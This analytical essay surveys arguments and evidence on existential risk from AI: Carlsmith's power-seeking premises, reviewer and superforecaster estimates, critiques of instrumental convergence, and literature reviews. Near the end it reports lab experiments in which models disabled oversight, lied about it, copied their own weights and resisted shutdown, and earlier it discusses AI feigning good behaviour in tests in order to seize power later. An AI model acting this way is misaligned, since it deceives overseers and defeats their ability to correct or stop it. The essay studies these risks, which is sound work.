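The number needed here is how much extra research the next improvement in AI will produce, and METR's estimate does not include it. A single average for the year can't show whether the acceleration was still growing at the end. Cotra's third step is some evidence that it was, because the effect of a constant boost would have begun to fade. But Anthropic's staff and computing power presumably also grew that year, and a self-sustaining loop would have to continue without that growth.

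Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that gains from automation across the field have not reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

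Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes returns above the threshold, which is disputed. But forecasts that progress would barely speed up have done badly. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

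Better estimates of λ and φ for a frontier company would need figures on its algorithmic progress and research bottlenecks. METR saw evidence on both at Anthropic, but the company redacted it.

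## The argument for existential risk, premise by premise

For faster AI research to lead to an existential catastrophe, AI systems would also have to act against people's interests, and people would have to fail to stop them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out the reasoning in six premises and gave each one a probability, so that readers could see where they disagreed. The argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

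### Six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans.

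Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
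| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems reflects opposing considerations. Developers select AI systems that perform well on measurable tests, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But fifty years is a long time to work on the problem, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

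A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and falls far short of the loss of all human power. Carlsmith still gives a 40 percent chance that damage on this scale would grow into total disempowerment. A world that had deployed such systems and suffered that much harm would already have failed to respond to warnings.

Carlsmith warns against taking the result too seriously. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave anything from 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He suspects that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI. The calculation also leaves out some routes to disaster. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point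 or two for such cases. He does not count catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh (to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent) would be enough to double the total to 10 percent.

### Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters

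Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, invited reviews of the report. Twelve reviewers published overall estimates of the risk by 2070, with a median of about 3 percent. The two highest were more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of MIRI, and 65 percent, from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The lowest was 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, from Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis.

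The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to assess the same premises. The table compares their median answers from May 2023, given after they had challenged one another's views, with the answers of Carlsmith and four of the reviewers.

| | APS systems possible | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
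|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace, a philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

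Wallace and the software engineer both estimated 2 percent, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thought misaligned ones would almost certainly do enormous damage. The engineer expected this to be possible by then, but thought early warnings would lead people to prevent the damage. News that APS systems were coming soon should therefore make Wallace much more worried and the engineer hardly more worried.

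Most of the difference between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises, the difficulty of building safe systems and the loss of human power. If Thorstad accepted Carlsmith's figures for both, his total would rise to 0.7 percent.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology but much less pessimistic about what would follow. Their figures imply a 42 percent chance that people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so and find safe ones much harder to build, compared with Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their figures for the last three premises multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 25 percent. They also gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200.

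Carlsmith moved his estimates only slightly towards those of the superforecasters. He had already allowed for many thoughtful people seeing less risk than he does, and he did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive.

### Multiplying many steps

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, but his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall median, though this isn't necessarily a mistake, because group medians don't have to multiply to the overall median. Kokotajlo was one of several reviewers who thought the method itself lowers the estimate.

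Soares explains the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability of around 50 percent. Six steps at 50 percent multiply to about 1.6 percent, and three steps to 12.5 percent. The final estimate then depends largely on the number of steps, when it should depend on evidence about AI.

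Soares suspects that people forget to update as they go through the list. Someone asked about the fifth premise has to imagine a world where the first four have come true. In that world, whoever predicted all four was probably right about something important, and whatever caused them, such as incompetent governments, may make the fifth likely too. Later conditional probabilities should therefore often be close to 100 percent, but cautious people rarely write such numbers.

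The same technique can also raise the estimated risk. Soares constructs an argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive even if not all three conditions hold. For example, a mediocre research community could solve an easy problem.

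Carlsmith also defended splitting arguments into steps, because treating the steps as one can hide how many things have to happen. Multiplying probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He thinks the AI argument has at least two or three separate parts, because people can reasonably be unsure whether AI will arrive, whether it will be hard to align, and whether everyone will fail to cope. He conceded that a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment may be more closely linked than his figures implied.

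Carlsmith's three-premise version gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 5 percent again. This is a weak check, because he already had the longer version in mind. Soares's answers are more informative. They came to 77 percent in three steps and 69 percent in six, so using six steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points. That effect is too small to explain the gap of more than seventy points between him and Carlsmith.

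### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
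- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but destroying humanity wouldn't serve its goals.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy humanity.

"AI Survival Stories" raises problems for each of the four ways it says humanity might survive. Rapid progress and heavy investment count against a technical plateau. A ban on AI research needs worldwide agreement, even though every country and company would gain by breaking it. AI systems' goals might not keep them from destroying humanity, because the systems may compete with people for scarce resources and resist human control. Oversight depends on fallible people and off switches, and it has to work for thousands of years.

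Even an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned in this sense. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such indifference would last, because companies would have no use for an AI that ignored them and would go back to building useful ones.

The table shows their calculations for five imaginary people. Each figure is the chance that a layer holds if the ones to its left have failed.

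| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their views on any one layer differ only by a factor of nine. (The paper mistakenly applies the 6,561 to their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of about three.)

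#### When the failures have a common cause

Because these are conditional probabilities, the calculation stays correct even if the layers tend to fail together. But thinking conditionally is hard, and people may instead judge each layer separately and multiply, which works only if the failures are independent.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each of the four layers fails 10 percent of the time if progress is slow and 90 percent of the time if it is fast. Each layer then has a 50 percent chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33 percent, instead of the 6 percent it would be if they failed independently. With six steps, Soares's 1.6 percent would become 27 percent.

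One layer's failure could also make another's less likely. If early failures of alignment frighten governments into a ban, for example, the risk falls below 6 percent. When each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the overall risk could be anything from zero to 50 percent, depending on how the failures are related. When each has a 90 percent chance, the range is only 60 to 90 percent, so the relationship matters much less for pessimistic estimates.

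Cappelen and colleagues describe the problems facing the four layers as structurally independent, but acknowledge some overlap. For instance, an AI in conflict with humanity is both misaligned and harder to oversee.

#### Who has to prove what

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent. To get a lower figure, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance of saving humanity must also be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would save it if the plateaus don't. They think people who dismiss the risk should have to explain how humanity will survive.

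This argument assumes, however, that destruction will happen unless something prevents it. Thorstad, who put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at one in a thousand, would see the survival stories very differently. The "moderate" 50 percent also has the weakness that Soares found in Carlsmith's method. A fifth layer at 50 percent would halve the risk, and Cappelen and colleagues mention extra possibilities, such as hostile AI systems that keep one another in check.

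Their figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years, and destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI governs and people otherwise live freely. The long period matters a lot for oversight because a risk of 0.01 percent a year amounts to about 0.5 percent over fifty years and 26 percent over three thousand.

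### Would AI systems seek power?

Both arguments rely on the instrumental convergence thesis to explain why AI systems would come into conflict with people. The thesis is that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual version of this thesis is much too weak to support a prediction of catastrophe.

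Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that pursues power may also want only a little of it. The argument for existential risk depends on AI systems wanting power so much, and caring so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

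Defenders usually try to fill this gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Known examples of training gone wrong mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

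Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is good evidence against the old fear that a powerful AI would take its instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with real power, because the model only had to recognize the right answer to an easy moral question. By contrast, Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark study as evidence that some AI systems already seek power, but seeking power in a benchmark is very different from trying to take over the world.

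#### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or enter a room with three others and stay in whichever it likes best. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, it has a 75 percent chance of preferring the room. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, of all the ways to shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states, at least as many favor the choice with more options as favor the choice with fewer. Since shutdown closes off all other options, they concluded that such agents would tend to avoid it. They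 also conjectured that the agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem concerns shutdown, and an agent can resist being switched off without wanting to rule the world. An agent that aims to save whales, for example, would also prefer to stay on. Turner and colleagues offer little argument for the further step from resisting shutdown to gathering resources.

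Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has twelve states, and the agent counts sheep in each of them. By the same counting, the agent's favorite outcome is now in Dreamland 80 percent of the time (12 out of 15). If most AI systems would choose Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sensible agent would see that the twelve states are practically the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, and doesn't support the original conclusion about shutdown.

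Finally, an agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values would matter only if training could just as easily have produced any of them. Nobody trains AI by assigning rewards to outcomes at random, so the proof needs to be combined with evidence about the goals that training produces.

#### Other formal results

According to Bales and colleagues, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found in his own formal analysis that some of the usual subgoals are plausibly useful for most goals and others are not. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found some tendency for agents to keep their options open. But disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. Like Turner's positive results, Gallow's negative ones are limited by the assumption that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires.

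The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who gave a 3.5 percent estimate as one of Carlsmith's reviewers, takes a middle position in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often predicts little, because we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If Tarsney is right, we may learn little from today's AI systems about whether much more capable ones would seek power, since none of today's systems has a good chance of gaining that much.

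Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is convincing, but the theorems are only one argument for the thesis. Carlsmith's premise is also weaker than the claim Thorstad wants evidence for, that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. It requires only that some deployed systems do so, in a world where safe ones are much harder to build. But a few systems could disempower humanity only if they were extraordinarily capable or other systems joined them, so the less common power-seeking is, the harder it is to defend the premise that humanity loses power.

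### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, an AI intelligent enough to take over the world wouldn't necessarily be wise enough not to want to. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding effective ways to reach a goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that plays chess to lose. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't make it try to win or to reduce poverty.

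Vincent Müller, who ran the 2012–2013 expert survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon object that the case for existential risk relies on two notions of intelligence. They accept that an AI skilled at reaching goals might have any goal. But they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a more general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such an AI, they say, would try to make its goals rational and ethically coherent, so it might not keep a terrible one. If they are right, no single kind of intelligence makes an AI both dangerous and indifferent to ethics.

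Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without going through any such moral transformation. If people can be generally intelligent and dangerous, AI systems presumably can too.

Müller and Cannon could answer that dictators reason badly about ethics and that a superintelligence would do better. But the argument for existential risk doesn't require general intelligence in their sense. Carlsmith defines advanced AI by the tasks it can do, and Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better word for what makes an AI dangerous. A system could be very good at hacking, weapons design and persuasion without evaluating whether its own goals were worth having.

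Even so, the orthogonality thesis does little to show that AI is dangerous. As Carlsmith notes, intelligence and terrible goals might rarely occur together in practice, even if nothing rules out the combination in principle. Bales and colleagues think both sides should pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have, given their training and their designers' intentions. They add that some advanced systems might not have goals in the relevant sense. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that advanced systems without such goals are both possible and desirable, while Carlsmith expects that many useful tasks will require planning.

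### Would people deploy it, and could they stop it?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that extinction probabilities should guide policy, and they also reject the view of AI behind those probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without any scientific breakthrough. Companies may develop new methods quickly, but other organizations take much longer to adopt them, especially where mistakes can be fatal.

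Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They argue that even a very clever system can affect the world only through the access that people give it or fail to block. An AI will have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone lets it make important decisions, and a system that dangerously misreads its instructions would fail at that stage. They would rely on familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

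Carlsmith agrees with part of this, since he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. But a system that understood its situation might behave well in tests so that people would deploy it, and then keep behaving well for years until seizing power was worth the risk. Its good record in unimportant jobs would then be poor evidence about what it would do in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as a serious engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree largely about whether developers can reliably detect deception.

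Carlsmith is also less confident that everyone will be careful. A cautious company may wait for more evidence, but a reckless competitor can deploy a system that seems profitable and pressure the others to follow. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not help much if the reckless organization were an army or an AI company using its own models.

#### Learning from accidents

If people deploy a dangerous system, its first failures might be survivable but frightening enough to change policy. Carlsmith points out that countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. He therefore sees a good chance that people would contain early failures and correct their causes.

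Soares expects much less from such warnings. In his exchange with Carlsmith, he calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks, and predicts that it won't even lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. AI has far more money and enthusiasm behind it than that research does. He thinks useful warnings will be rare, because few systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

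Carlsmith answered with a scenario in which an AI tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, kills 50 million people, and is stopped only after governments shut down the entire internet. He thought this would lead to research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such an extreme event might be enough, but doubted that it would happen.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that small accidents are likely but rarely change policy, while an accident large enough to produce a ban is much less likely. For a ban, it must also be clear that AI caused the accident and that a minor fix wouldn't have prevented it. Even then, the past responses they cite have not lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

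They argue that safety research can backfire by preventing a smaller disaster that might have led people to ban AI development before a larger one. Suppose a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody feels any urgency, so development continues, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since the harm would be certain and the ban wouldn't be. They recommend preparing to use any accident or near miss that does occur to build support for a ban.

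### Is losing power a catastrophe?

Carlsmith's last premise is mostly about ethics. He gives a 95 percent chance that a permanent, unintended loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters' median was 40 percent. The reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 50 percent, arguing that the systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones.

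Carlsmith thinks it might turn out to be right to share power with some AI systems, because they may be conscious or have legitimate claims to rights. He worries that people could lose control before they understand what they are giving up, and so never get to make that choice. Without this premise, his estimates imply a 5.4 percent chance that humanity loses power by 2070, and the superforecasters' medians imply 0.5 percent, a difference of a factor of ten instead of 25.

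## Reviews of the literature

Few readers have time to check every premise, survey and model themselves, so many rely on literature reviews. How far to trust a review depends on how the reviewers chose and used their sources.

A systematic review lists the search terms used in databases, the rules for including a work, and the number of works dropped at each step, so that another team can repeat the process. A narrative review discusses the works its writers find important. An official evidence synthesis is much like a narrative review, but governments or international bodies commission it, and many more people write it and comment on drafts.

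Systematic reviews work best in fields such as medicine, where several trials of a drug measure the same thing and reviewers can combine the results into a more precise estimate. Reviewers can't combine arguments this way. If ten papers repeat Bostrom's reasoning about superintelligence, they contain one argument and share any flaw in it. A systematic review of such papers can show what researchers have published and what they have neglected. A narrative review is better suited to judging the quality of the arguments, although readers can't easily tell what it leaves out. An official synthesis can show what a large and varied group of experts will accept in a published text.

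### What two searches found

In 2015 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy published an early narrative survey of the field. They sorted proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI into action by society (such as regulating research), external limits on the system (such as confining it) and internal ones (such as building in safe goals). McLean, Read and colleagues noted in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) that fewer than a third of that survey's 314 sources were peer-reviewed journal articles, and that many of those were not directly about AI.

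McLean and colleagues searched systematically to find out how much formal science there was. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) ran a similar search four years later for *AI going rogue?*, but they call the paper an integrative narrative review because they interpreted the studies they found instead of tabulating results.

| | McLean and colleagues | Bareis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of search | 26 August 2020 | 27 September 2024 |
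| Databases | Scopus, Web of Science, ACM | Scopus, Web of Science |
| Records found | 136 | 233 |
| Left without duplicates | 97 | 188 |
| Left after screening titles and abstracts | 17 | 110 |
| Left after full reading | 11 | 81 |
| Added from bibliographies | 5 | none |
| Papers reviewed | 16 | 81 |

The two teams used different search terms, so the totals don't show that the literature grew fivefold. The first team searched for phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" together with words such as "risk", and the second searched for phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction" together with AI.

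Of the 16 papers in the earlier review, eight were philosophical discussions, five used some kind of model, two assessed existing risk standards or international law, and one was a survey of public perceptions. Thirteen discussed AGI without specifying what the system would do. McLean and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because formal risk assessment needs a description of a system's tasks and goals. That is a natural requirement in their fields, human factors and safety science. A philosopher might reply that the argument is meant to cover any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its task.

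The reviewers assume that people will create AGI and do not judge how likely a catastrophe is. They conclude that the possible risks are wide-ranging, that the research is limited, and that the field needs more rigorous work.

The review included only 16 papers, partly because its rules excluded books, conference papers and preprints. The reviewers acknowledge that computer scientists routinely publish new research at conferences. Although the search was repeatable, it left out two works central to the debate: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was ineligible because it is a book, and Chalmers's 2010 article on the singularity, which is not among the 16 even though it appeared in a journal.

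### Two attempts to weigh the case

Bales and colleagues chose two influential arguments, one about power-seeking and one about the singularity, and left out human misuse of AI. This let them use the best version of each argument wherever it appeared, including in books and unpublished manuscripts. They do not describe a literature search.

In their view, neither the advocates nor the critics of the singularity hypothesis have made a fully convincing case, and it is "unsettled" whether advanced AI will seek power or improve itself rapidly. They think both sides have neglected the basic question of whether intelligence has the mathematical structure needed for proportional increases to make sense. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, "10 percent more intelligent" has no meaning, and nobody can state Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

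The three philosophers also take part in the debate. Bales has criticised in print one argument that AI systems will have goals, and Kirk-Giannini has co-written a paper arguing that AI agents built on language models reduce the risk of catastrophe. Perhaps unsurprisingly, they call for more philosophical research, just as the safety scientists called for more risk modelling.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) examines how strong the evidence is that AI systems will develop the wrong goals and seek power. Hadshar read the literature, compiled a database of documented cases, and interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI and none of whom was a skeptic. Hadshar explained that a representative sample was too expensive and that these people knew the evidence best. This selection was sensible for finding evidence but less suitable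 for judging its strength.

The strength of the evidence varied:

- **Specification gaming**, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective but not the intention behind it, had strong evidence. In one deployed case from 2019, a healthcare system used predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, it rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic conditions.
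- **Goal misgeneralization**, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere, had only speculative evidence. All the examples came from demonstrations, and none did any harm.
- **Power-seeking** had strong theoretical arguments behind it but little empirical support.

Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", which made it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. The interviewees mostly agreed that the evidence was at least somewhat speculative. One conceded that it was weaker than what people normally expect before they adopt expensive policies.

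#### What has changed since 2023

Hadshar wrote that there were no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. That is now out of date, at least for laboratory tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to new servers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) adds that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down, and that cases of agents violating instructions are accumulating.

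These results are still far from an attempt to take over the world. In the experiments on disabling oversight, researchers told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs", which may explain much of the behavior. But the results are stronger evidence than Hadshar's, which came mainly from simple agents in toy environments and language models that expressed a willingness to seek power.

The theoretical case for power-seeking, by contrast, has met serious objections. Hadshar called the formal case relatively strong, relying partly on proofs by Turner and colleagues. Thorstad has since argued that we can infer little from those proofs about what trained systems will do. Someone repeating the review today should probably put less weight on the proofs and more on the experiments, though they might well reach the same verdict.

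### Each side on the other

Two of the reviews examine beliefs their authors disagree with. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected about 35 objections to worrying about AI and sorted them into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. They range from "superintelligence is impossible" to "let the smarter beings win". He built on earlier lists by Turing, Stuart Russell and others. The paper describes no systematic search, so the collection doesn't show how common each objection is among researchers.

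Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent, ends by suggesting ways to reduce skepticism, which he compares to climate change denial. That comparison requires a scientific consensus, and he cites the consensus of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are worried. Climate scientists also have measurements, whereas Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker than the evidence about existing systems, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

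Bareis and colleagues come from technology assessment, which studies the social effects of new technologies and the visions of the future surrounding them. They hold that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of an AI catastrophe, so they looked at what makes the predictions seem plausible, including metaphors, exaggerations and omissions. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

Many of the 81 papers compare machines with people as if the two were rivals, and many define dangerous AI by traits such as consciousness or sentience. Calculations of dates and probabilities are common. Almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, infrastructure and politics. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe are speculative "wishful-worries", a borrowed term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the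 real ones. They don't think policymakers should prioritize these worries.

The finding about omissions is the most important, since a shortage of chips or energy could stop an intelligence explosion. However, it applies only to journal articles. Economists and forecasters have studied these bottlenecks in detail, often in working papers and reports that a search of two journal databases would probably miss. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture every view in the field, and that critics of the existential risk literature seem to publish elsewhere.

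The finding about consciousness counts against papers whose arguments rely on consciousness, but the main argument for existential risk does not rely on it. Carlsmith's premises don't mention it, and Bales and colleagues say that the power-seeking argument does not assume it. Dramatic language is also weak evidence about whether a prediction is true. A review of rhetoric can show that authors have not justified their confidence, but that does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

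Bareis and colleagues' starting point also leads them to group together people who want opposite things. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to put existential risk at the center of US policy, even though they call him an accelerationist.

Yampolskiy and his opponents question each other's motives. He compares AI developers who dismiss the risk to tobacco company representatives, because their careers depend on the product. Bareis and colleagues advise readers to ask whether people who warn of catastrophe stand to gain financially or politically from the attention. Each side may be right about some of the other's motives, but readers still have to assess the arguments.

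### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned an international report on the science of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, written by more than thirty people, came out in February 2026. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then three groups commented on the full text: an advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated members of the advisory panel. The list of countries does not include the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

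The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. They used evidence published before December 2025 and focused on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, leaving many present-day harms to other assessments. This focus gives loss of control more prominence than it would have in a survey of all concerns about AI.

The contributors disagree about existential risk more than those of any other review here. The writers include Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, but also Sayash Kapoor, who rejects extinction probabilities as a guide to policy. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey.

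#### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The chapter mostly sets aside the possibility that people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

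They conclude that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They also say there is too little evidence to determine whether the systems' current behavior would lead to it.

They give no probability. They write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible, and they cite six works for the first view and four for the second. They don't estimate how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell whether the skeptics are half the field or a small minority. Leaving out a percentage is defensible, given how much survey answers depend on wording and on who responds.

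Their account of why experts disagree is more useful. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and how people will deploy it. Carlsmith's reviewers differed on roughly the same points.

They are similarly noncommittal about the singularity hypothesis. They consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow down, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically", for example because AI speeds up AI research.

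#### Ten months later

Some of this was soon out of date. The report's examples of progress included gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but by November a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Bengio and colleagues also wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By spring, a model could complete tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with 80 percent reliability. If "reliably" also meant about 80 percent of the time, the length of tasks had doubled more than two and a half times. At the rate the report cites, one doubling every seven months, that should have taken about a year and a half.

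A heading in the chapter on loss of control reads "long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". That is hard to maintain after 10,000 AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem, at least in mathematics, where a system can check its own progress. This doesn't show that AI can now escape human control, which would also require evading people trying to stop it. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed makes the slowdown scenario less likely in the near term than it seemed in February.

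The United Nations panel's preliminary report, from July, is a more recent synthesis by 40 experts. They write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. They broadly agree with the findings, but no member has to endorse every point.

The two official syntheses are not independent, however. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).
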